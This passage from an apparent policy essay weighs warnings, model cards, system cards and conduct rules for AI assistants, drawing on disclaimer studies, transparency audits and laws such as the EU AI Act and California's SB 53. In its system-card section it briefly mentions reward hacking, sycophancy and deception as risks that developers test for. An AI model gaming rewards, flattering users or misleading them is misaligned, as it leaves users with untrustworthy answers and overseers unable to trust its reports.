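These figures have limitations. The researchers ran all the tests in 2025, so they compared older models with newer ones and didn't record what users saw in 2022. The 2022 figure rests on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its mental-health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. The image average for 2025 also doesn't match the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. Finally, the researchers used the models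 through the developer interface, which doesn't show the small print that ChatGPT users see under the text box.

The definition of a disclaimer matters most. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice, so "See your doctor" didn't count. Other researchers have since used different definitions and got very different results. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models and counted referrals to a professional. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about back pain. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, used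 a definition close to Sharma's.

| Study | Models | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Four 2025 models, queried February–April 2025 | An explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional | 0.97% of text answers |
| Reis and colleagues | Four models, queried July 2025 | Advice to consult a medical professional | 97% of text answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten models, queried November 2025 | Statements such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" | 82.8% of text answers, 28% of image answers |
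| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude | An explicit statement that the model can't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis | 96.9%, 76.8% and 60.0% of image answers |

Grok 3 appears in two of these studies. None of its answers to Sharma's questions contained a disclaimer, while 89% of its answers to Reis's patients told them plainly to see a professional, sometimes urgently. So newer models had largely stopped stating that they weren't doctors, at least in Sharma's tests, but they still referred people to doctors. A worried parent may well find the referral more useful. The hip study's result is harder to explain by differences in what counts as a disclaimer. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate there was close to 97%, compared with 2% or less for late-2024 versions on Sharma's chest X-rays, so the task and the wording of the question must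 matter a great deal too.

Pataranutaporn's theory that competition caused the decline is plausible, but none of this establishes it. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, because companies don't publish how they design these safeguards. They did find that models which read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which fits another explanation. Developers may have decided that better models needed less hedging.

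A mandate would at least make warnings consistent across companies. Among 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash attached a disclaimer to 69% of its chest X-ray answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 attached one to none of theirs, so whether a patient got the warning depended on which company's model she used.

### What the proposals would require

The Washington Examiner article proposes a "black box warning" on every AI product, modeled on the boxed warnings on drug labels. It would cover confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and the danger that a system will help with harmful requests. Congress would set one national standard, and executives would be accountable in court for releasing unsafe systems. The comparison with drugs is loose, however, because a boxed warning names a serious danger of a particular drug or class of drugs. The AI warning would be generic, with the same four cautions on everything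 from a homework app to a payroll tool.

Gerke's far more specific plan would require eleven kinds of information on the label of any AI medical device, including its approved use, how the developer validated it, what data went into it, and its limitations and precautions. The label would be modeled on the nutrition facts panel on packaged food, and if a device kept learning after its release, its label would change with it. By the time she wrote, the FDA had cleared or approved more than 520 AI devices, and many came with no breakdown of their data by sex or race.

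Medical device rules mostly don't cover wellness apps. In *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2024) explain that health regulators will never review most of these apps, though people bring mental-health crises to them and the apps sometimes respond in ways that make harm more likely. The case for mandatory disclosure in health and wellness apps starts from this gap. To close it, the disclosure duty would have to depend on what people use an app for, since a company can avoid the device rules by marketing its product as wellness.

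Data & Society, a research institute, interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support and found that they already knew they weren't talking to a human. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, therefore argues that reminders should also describe the system's limitations, its cognitive and mental-health risks, and the signs that a user is becoming dependent. Companies would have to show these reminders regularly and during emotionally heavy exchanges, which the software would need to recognise. Oduro doesn't expect reminders to be enough, and also recommends limits on design, independent audits, and penalties for marketing that implies a chatbot can replace a clinician.

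Singapore has gone further than most governments on disclosure for general-purpose assistants, though its measures are voluntary. IMDA asks companies to publish a "chatbot info card" covering what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report problems. A safety statement and a link to the card should appear when someone first uses the product. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, compared the card to a medicine label, which gives the essentials without the scientific detail. Google, Meta and several Singaporean companies plan to issue cards by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots*. Teo had said in May that the government would see how well labels worked "before deciding to take the next step" (Malay Mail, 2026).

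IMDA sets a low bar for these cards. Each of the four areas needs one "substantive" disclosure. IMDA's example is a statement that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before making important decisions, which is very close to ChatGPT's existing disclaimer. Companies may also describe their safeguards in words, without publishing test scores.

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply fair balance itself to AI advertising. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* would require AI tools to disclose when they show sponsored content, but it does not cover the tools' own risks. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) does not include balanced advertising among the common themes it identifies. Supporters have argued for most parts of such a rule, but apparently nobody has drafted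 one yet.

### How far the drug comparison holds

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose assistant has no approved use, which the AI Now Institute considers the main limit on borrowing from the FDA's approach. Regulators can test whether an application is safe and effective for a given purpose, but they may have no workable way to list the underlying model's possible harms in advance.

This most weakens the argument about what sellers know. A failure rate has to be for a particular task, such as misread rashes per hundred photographs, and an assistant that people use for tax returns, poetry and chest pain has no single rate. Its maker still knows a good deal that its users don't, including the results of any tests it has run. But a drug company also has results from a trial of a specific product for a specific purpose, and an AI company has the equivalent only if it has chosen a purpose and tested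 its product for it.

The argument about one-sided promotion can still apply to AI products that lack a defined use, because fair balance depends on what an advertisement claims, and an advertisement can specify a use. If a company shows its assistant diagnosing a rash, a regulator could ask it to state, in comparable depth, which rashes the assistant tends to misread and on which skin tones. A regulator would have much less basis for requiring specific risk information in an advertisement that only invites people to "ask anything." AI companies could respond to a balance rule by making all their advertising that vague, like reminder advertisements for drugs. That might be an improvement on the rash advertisement, but it would leave viewers with no risk information.

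The right to know and the argument from competition both apply to products without a defined use. People can be entitled to hear about the risks of a general-purpose product, and competition can weaken its warnings; the models that Sharma and colleagues tested were all general-purpose. But neither argument establishes what a warning should contain. The two arguments would justify requiring every company to carry the same notice, and a legislature that relied on them alone could easily end up mandating "AI can make mistakes".

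European law already places heavier duties on chatbots whose makers have declared a medical purpose. Chatbots that count as medical devices of Class IIa or above are also high-risk under the AI Act, while general well-being chatbots typically fall into the limited-risk category, according to *Reaching the last mile* (2026). But a parent who sends a general assistant a photo of a rash is using it for much the same purpose, even though its maker never declared a medical one.

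## Model cards and system cards as disclosure to experts

Drug companies write a medicine's full label for doctors and pharmacists. Most patients never read it and don't need to, because a prescriber who knows the label decides whether the drug suits them. Supporters of expert disclosure want a similar arrangement for AI. A consumer has no good way to judge whether a developer tested a model properly, or what a benchmark error rate means for her own question, but an intermediary may be able to. A hospital's purchasing team can turn a product down, and a journalist who finds a serious weakness can report it.

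Disclosure to experts avoids the airtime limits of drug commercials, since a technical document can be as long as its subject needs. It also doesn't rely on the attention of ordinary users. But it will protect those users only if developers write down the facts that matter, competent people read them, and those readers can act on users' behalf.

### What goes into a model card

The standard format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they released. At the time, a company buying face-recognition software had no standard way to find out whose faces it got wrong. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial systems couldn't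 detect her face. She and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to measure such differences before release and report error rates for each group. As a precedent, they cited the FDA, which in 1998 told drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

Their card has nine sections, which they illustrated with a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

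| Section | What the developer writes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Fun applications such as drawing cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could change performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant |
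| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way | Four error rates, including missed smiles and false alarms |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as possible | Another part of that collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
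| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures; the model infers nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests needed | No results by race or skin type |

A reader can act on this card. When the detector reported that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer with many older customers might choose a different detector, and the developer could retrain the model with more photographs of older men, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested. A similar card for a skin-lesion detector would list its miss rate for each skin type, which could have warned the dermatologist in Gerke's melanoma example.

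Mitchell and colleagues expected most readers to be professionals, such as engineers, policymakers and organisations choosing software. They also hoped that people affected by a model's output would use the card to seek a remedy. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves those people.

### How system cards grew out of model cards

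A model card describes only the model. ChatGPT also includes filters, hidden instructions, connected tools and a user interface, any of which can make the product safer or more dangerous. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone.

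Meta later published 22 system cards for general readers, explaining, for example, how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same name for much more technical documents, which report how a new model did in safety tests, some of them run by outside organisations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes investigations of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, and an assessment of the model's welfare.

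These documents are far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 200.

As the cards grew longer, their subject also changed. The smile detector's card gives error rates for the one task the model performs, while a frontier system card mostly covers what a general-purpose model might be capable of, such as helping someone make a weapon. That information is important, but a buyer who wants to know how often the assistant misreads a rash on dark skin could read all 200 pages without finding out.

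### What audits have found

The largest audit of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because its data come from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. About 43% had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They also searched all 32,111 cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

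| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. The average card was 191 words long. Completion rates for most sections, including limitations and evaluation, were falling over time. A keyword search can miss limitations described in unusual words, but such misses are unlikely to explain a gap this wide between coverage of training and coverage of limitations.

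Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 appear to have got it from model-building software that writes part of the card automatically. Developers may document more when their tools do it by default, though software can estimate carbon emissions far more easily than it can identify a model's weaknesses.

Later audits used stricter criteria. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements, mainly from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and checked ten cards against them. Five came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and together those five met only 13 of the requirements. The other five, for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, met 11. Nearly all ten explained the model's purpose, but none explained how users could interpret its predictions, and only one reported an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers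 see the cards as marketing.

Ten cards is a small sample, and a developer could reasonably object to some of the 43 requirements, such as the one for an account of the model's benefits to the environment. But as in the older audit, developers documented their models' capabilities much more fully than their risks.

Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across five frontier developers' documents and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, so even an expert would struggle to compare two models. They then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, with safety topics weighted most heavily. The leading developers scored about 80%, and most others below 60%.

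Documentation was weakest on deception, meaning whether a model misleads its users. Each of the 50 models could earn four points on this topic, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and 116 of 200 on child safety. These figures are rough, since Mamirov and colleagues apparently didn't check the automatic grades against human ones. Still, developers on average earned less than half the marks for documenting hallucination, the risk most relevant to anyone who asks a chatbot a factual question.

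The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, grades companies instead of individual documents. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and what happens after release. The last gap is serious for consumers because it conceals how many people ask an assistant medical questions and how they fare.

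The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The audits also disagree about individual companies. In the same month that Wan and colleagues published xAI's score of 14, Mamirov and colleagues put the company among the leaders at about 80%. Timing may explain some of the gap, because Stanford finalised its scores before October 2025 and xAI published its Grok 4.1 card in November. The teams also measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety tests and severe risks, which xAI's card emphasises, while the Stanford index includes many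 questions about data, labour and computing. A buyer who relied on one score could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a buyer who relied on the other.

### Who reads the cards

Very few studies seem to have looked at whether anyone reads this material. Liang and colleagues ran the closest thing to an experiment. In November 2022, a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote model cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

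Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 48%, and the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference very well.

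Even the better result shows only that a fuller card can make a model more popular, not that anyone understood the limitations section or rejected an unsuitable model because of it.

There is limited evidence on whether model cards improve understanding. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and others, which found that interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better. The study's 30 participants were specialists and analysts who used such models at work. There appears to be no similar test of how well members of the public understand current system cards, which can run to 200 pages and would be poorly suited to such a test.

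The Stanford scores are indirect evidence that professional buyers push companies to disclose more. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78. Companies that sell to consumers, or to both, scored much lower. Corporate customers may be demanding documentation that consumers don't ask for, which would fit the case for expert disclosure. But Wan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into the exercise.

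### What the law requires

Until recently developers published all of this voluntarily. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have now made parts of it compulsory.

| Law | Who receives the information | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Businesses that deploy high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
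| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model; the public, for a summary of training content only | Design, training, test results, capabilities and limits | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The public; a state emergency office | Intended uses and restrictions; for the largest developers, catastrophic risks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
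| New York RAISE Act | The public; the state | Similar to California's law | Signed in December 2025; due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| US health-IT rule | Clinicians and others who use certified records software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Applies since January 2025; the government proposed removing it in December 2025 |

Article 13 of the AI Act, which governs the instructions for high-risk systems, comes closest to a drug label. The provider must tell its business customers how accurate the system is, when it could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

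Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give a version of it to companies that build products on the model. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

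A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how to satisfy Article 53. It includes a standard form that marks whether each item goes to the AI Office, to national regulators or to companies building on the model. Makers of the most advanced models also send the AI Office a detailed safety report, but they have to publish at most a summary of it. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

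The public sees little of this paperwork. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information "behind closed doors". A regulator can be a good intermediary, with legal powers that journalists lack. But journalists and independent testers can't use confidential documents, and they might notice what an overstretched regulator missed.

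California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires more public disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, who must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all this in a system card, so the law largely makes an existing practice a minimum standard. A large developer that violates the law, for instance by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

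*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence for public bodies to check. The checking is less developed than the disclosure. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

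SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad advice about rashes that an assistant gives to thousands of parents in separate conversations would probably not qualify, so a developer could comply fully without ever mentioning it.

The health-IT rule addresses harm to individual patients from predictive tools in electronic records software, such as a program that flags patients likely to develop sepsis. The Department of Health and Human Services requires the software's developer to let clinicians see 31 "source attributes" of each tool it supplies, including its intended use, the uses to avoid, how the developer checked it for fairness and how it performed in outside tests. These attributes give the licensed professional treating the patient a version of the model card.

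In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation of health software. They stay in force until a final rule removes them, and it isn't clear whether the department has issued one. If a final rule does remove them, the United States will have abandoned the AI disclosure rule most like giving a drug's label to its prescriber.

### Developers choose the tests and write the results

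The main objection to all these documents is that the seller writes them. A system card, unlike a drug label, doesn't need an agency's approval. A developer can pick the tests on which its model does well, stop testing when the results look good, or describe a failure so vaguely that nobody notices it. Mitchell and colleagues conceded from the start that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones.

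Defenders reply that outsiders can check a claim once a company has published it. Mitchell and colleagues show how this could work in their second example, a card for a Google-built tool that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The card gave results for two versions of the tool. The first did badly on harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem users had already noticed. With results for both versions and a public set of test sentences, anyone could see whether the developer had fixed it. Publishing also carries legal risk under SB 53, and a false claim can give customers or investors grounds to sue.

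The reply only works if outsiders have enough detail to repeat a test, and at present they often don't. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many evaluations but tended to say too little about their methods for others to reproduce them. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

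The objection therefore seems right about most current documents, but it isn't a reason to stop publishing them. An outsider can compare companies' cards and notice that one has left out child safety, which would be impossible if none published anything. Longer cards won't solve the problem, because outsiders need the test questions, the methods and access to the model. Mitchell and colleagues recommended independent audits alongside the cards, and independent test figures already exist for some tasks.

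### Who takes the prescriber's place

A doctor who prescribes a drug has examined the patient, has a professional duty to her and can refuse to prescribe it. Some AI products have a roughly similar intermediary. For example, a hospital considering a diagnostic tool employs people who can read the documentation, test the tool on local patients and decide against it. Expert disclosure has the best chance of working in such cases.

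The European rules rely on intermediaries that are absent when a consumer signs up for an assistant directly. Article 13 of the AI Act protects people through the business that deploys a system, but the Act does not count someone using AI for personal purposes as a deployer. Article 53 requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so there is no separate company to receive the documents, and a company that did receive them would still have a commercial interest in selling its product.

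Journalists and independent testers can inform millions of people with one good investigation, which no doctor can do. But they don't know when a particular parent is about to rely on an assistant's reading of a photograph, so they can't stop her, and their findings can help only if she comes across them. The assistant may tell her to see a doctor, as the models that Reis and colleagues tested usually did. The doctor could act as a safeguard, but only if the parent follows that advice.

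American courts have faced a similar problem with drugs. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. In 1999, in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*, the New Jersey Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women. The court reasoned that a company that markets a drug to patients can't rely entirely on doctors to pass on the risks. Most states have not followed New Jersey, partly because a doctor still has to prescribe the drug. Companies also advertise chatbots directly to consumers, who don't need a prescription to use them, so the case for warning only experts is weaker for chatbots than it was for the implant.

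Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first decide whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. A system card can help a security researcher decide what to investigate, and Article 13 instructions can help an employer decide whether to buy hiring software. But none of the documents that these laws require is meant to help the parent decide whether to trust a particular answer about a rash.

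## The case for regulating conduct instead of mandating disclosure

A warning that an AI assistant may misread rashes can protect a child only if a parent reads it, understands it and acts on it. Advocates of conduct regulation would rather change the assistant, for example by requiring its developer to test it on photographs of rashes. The child would then have some protection even if the parent hadn't read the warning.

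The main arguments against disclosure predate chatbots and come from research on mortgages, medical consent, privacy policies and financial advice, where lawmakers have relied on disclosure for decades.

### Why disclosure might fail as a method

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred that require disclosures, including from pawnshops, dog breeders and hospitals. They then surveyed studies of whether disclosures work and concluded that disclosures regularly fail to improve people's decisions. They don't deny that information can help, but they object to the standard package of facts that a lawmaker chooses in advance and a seller must give to everyone. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do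 more harm than good".

Their explanation starts with lawmakers, who like disclosure because more information always seems better and requiring it seems to cost almost nothing. So they turn to it whenever a new problem appears, and the notices pile up. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb (2015) repeats their count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Each new notice takes attention from the others, as with California's Proposition 65 chemical warnings.

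Many readers lack the literacy or numeracy to use disclosures, and readers generally have little time for them. Richard Posner, a federal judge, recalled of his own home-loan papers, "I didn't read, I just signed". Many people also don't want to make the decision a disclosure is meant to inform. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment.

Sellers can comply with a disclosure mandate by printing text that helps nobody. One Illinois lending statute prescribes a statement about how "unearned finance charges under the Rule of 78ths" work, and a lender who prints it has complied whether or not any borrower understands it.

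Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that so many things must go right that success is unlikely. Suppose that a lawmaker must pick the right facts and a company must state them clearly, after which a user must notice them, read them, understand them and act on them. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 26% of the time. (The percentages are invented, but they show how moderate losses at each step add up.)

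Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that even a short, clear notice can't make a complicated choice simple. A borrower can use the annual percentage rate to compare two thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages, but she can't decide from the rate alone whether to take a shorter loan with higher monthly payments. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also expect lawmakers to keep adding to any short form. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and simplified it in 1980, yet reformers were making the same complaints after the 2008 financial crisis.

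### How long it would take to read everything

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how much time Americans would spend if, once a year, they read the privacy policy of every website they visited. A typical policy on a popular site had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

The number of sites was harder to estimate. Audience data suggested that an average user first met about 112 sites a month at home and 59 at work. McDonald and Cranor multiplied both figures by 12, then reduced them to allow for repeat visits:

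- At home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites a year
- At work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites a year
- Reading time: 1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That comes to 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. The total ranged from 181 to 304 hours a year, depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, because people in an online test typically needed about six minutes to find one basic fact in a policy.

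McDonald and Cranor valued the time needed to read privacy policies at $781 billion a year nationally, compared with about $21 billion in online advertising revenue. The dollar figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from reading at work, which they valued at twice the average wage. The estimate in hours is more reliable, but it may now be too low because, as the University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017) points out, it predates phones with dozens of apps.

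For AI products, the strength of this argument depends on how long the disclosure is. Everyone has time to read "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which takes about two seconds. A 200-page system card, at 400 words a page, would take more than five hours. A detailed consumer notice would fall in between, and people would get a new one with every app that added an assistant.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

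Ignored disclosures waste time, but some disclosures may do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when advisers reveal a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

In the first experiment, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each wrote down suggested values for an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and for some of these pairs a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

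| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed. When the estimator knew about the conflict, advisers suggested about $7 more than they believed. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and that they may also have felt less guilty because the estimator had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice somewhat more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

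Students tended to underestimate the coins' value, so inflated advice could be closer to the truth, which made these results hard to interpret. The second experiment therefore had 261 participants and used four real Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Their suggestions averaged about $204,000 when they earned more for accuracy, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. The finding that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate has since been replicated. The evidence that it leaves the people they advise worse off is weaker, and in the coin experiment the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

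Cain also describes an unpublished experiment that compared specific and vague warnings. In it, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the person "may have been trying" to sway them one way or another. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and neither warning made a significant difference.

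Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers believe their profession puts clients first, and increase it when they believe self-interest is normal. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, still argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest rather than just reveal them.

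These experiments seem most relevant to assistants whose makers earn money from their recommendations, such as those covered by the proposed AI Advertising Disclosure Act. A disclosure could relieve the guilt of the people who design and advertise an assistant, even though the software itself feels none. A company might promote medical uses more boldly once small print tells users to check the answers. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI companies behave this way.

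### Where disclosure has worked

Bubb accepts much of the critique and thinks a fair review would repeal many disclosure rules, but he rejects the proposed general presumption against disclosure. In his view, Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly refute one kind, the long document that equips a careful reader to weigh every consideration. Other kinds can apparently change behaviour without much improving what people know. When chain restaurants had to post calorie counts, the calories in the average Starbucks purchase fell by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts didn't improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice.

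Graphic cigarette labels also seem to work this way. One study estimated that they cut the smoking rate in Canada by 12% to 20%. But Bubb warns that such labels push everyone in the same direction. By his calculation, only 41.5% of American smokers underestimated their risk of dying from smoking, so a frightening picture would make the other 58.5% estimate their risk less accurately. This may be acceptable for cigarettes, because the government wants people to smoke less whatever they believe about the risk. It's a more serious problem for AI answers, many of which are correct. A label frightening enough to stop a parent from trusting a bad answer might also stop her from acting on a good one.

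Restaurant hygiene grades show how much the design of a disclosure matters. One study found that food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles required restaurants to post their grades. A later study found no health benefit in San Diego, where almost every restaurant got an A, or in New York City, where a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of its score the next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take this as evidence that accurate grades are hard to produce, while Bubb sees it as a reason to find out what Los Angeles did better.

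Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reached a more hopeful conclusion in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, which draws on 18 case studies. They found that people act on information if it is valuable to them, easy to understand and compatible with how they already make choices. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, because diners see it as they decide whether to go in. Fung, Graham and Weil closely examined the effects of eight policies and judged six to be moderately or highly effective. Eight selected cases can't show that three-quarters of all disclosure rules work, which Bubb doubts, but they are enough to refute the claim that disclosure always fails.

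A caution in the terms of service does badly by this standard, but a specific caution beside an answer about a rash would at least appear at the right time.

### What New York and California now require

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law against twelve categories of "unsafe" companion-chatbot features for users under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, lists what companies may no longer let a chatbot do with a child, including:

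- pretend to be a real person, or claim to be alive or have human emotions
- claim a romantic, personal or professional relationship with the child, or to be an authority figure
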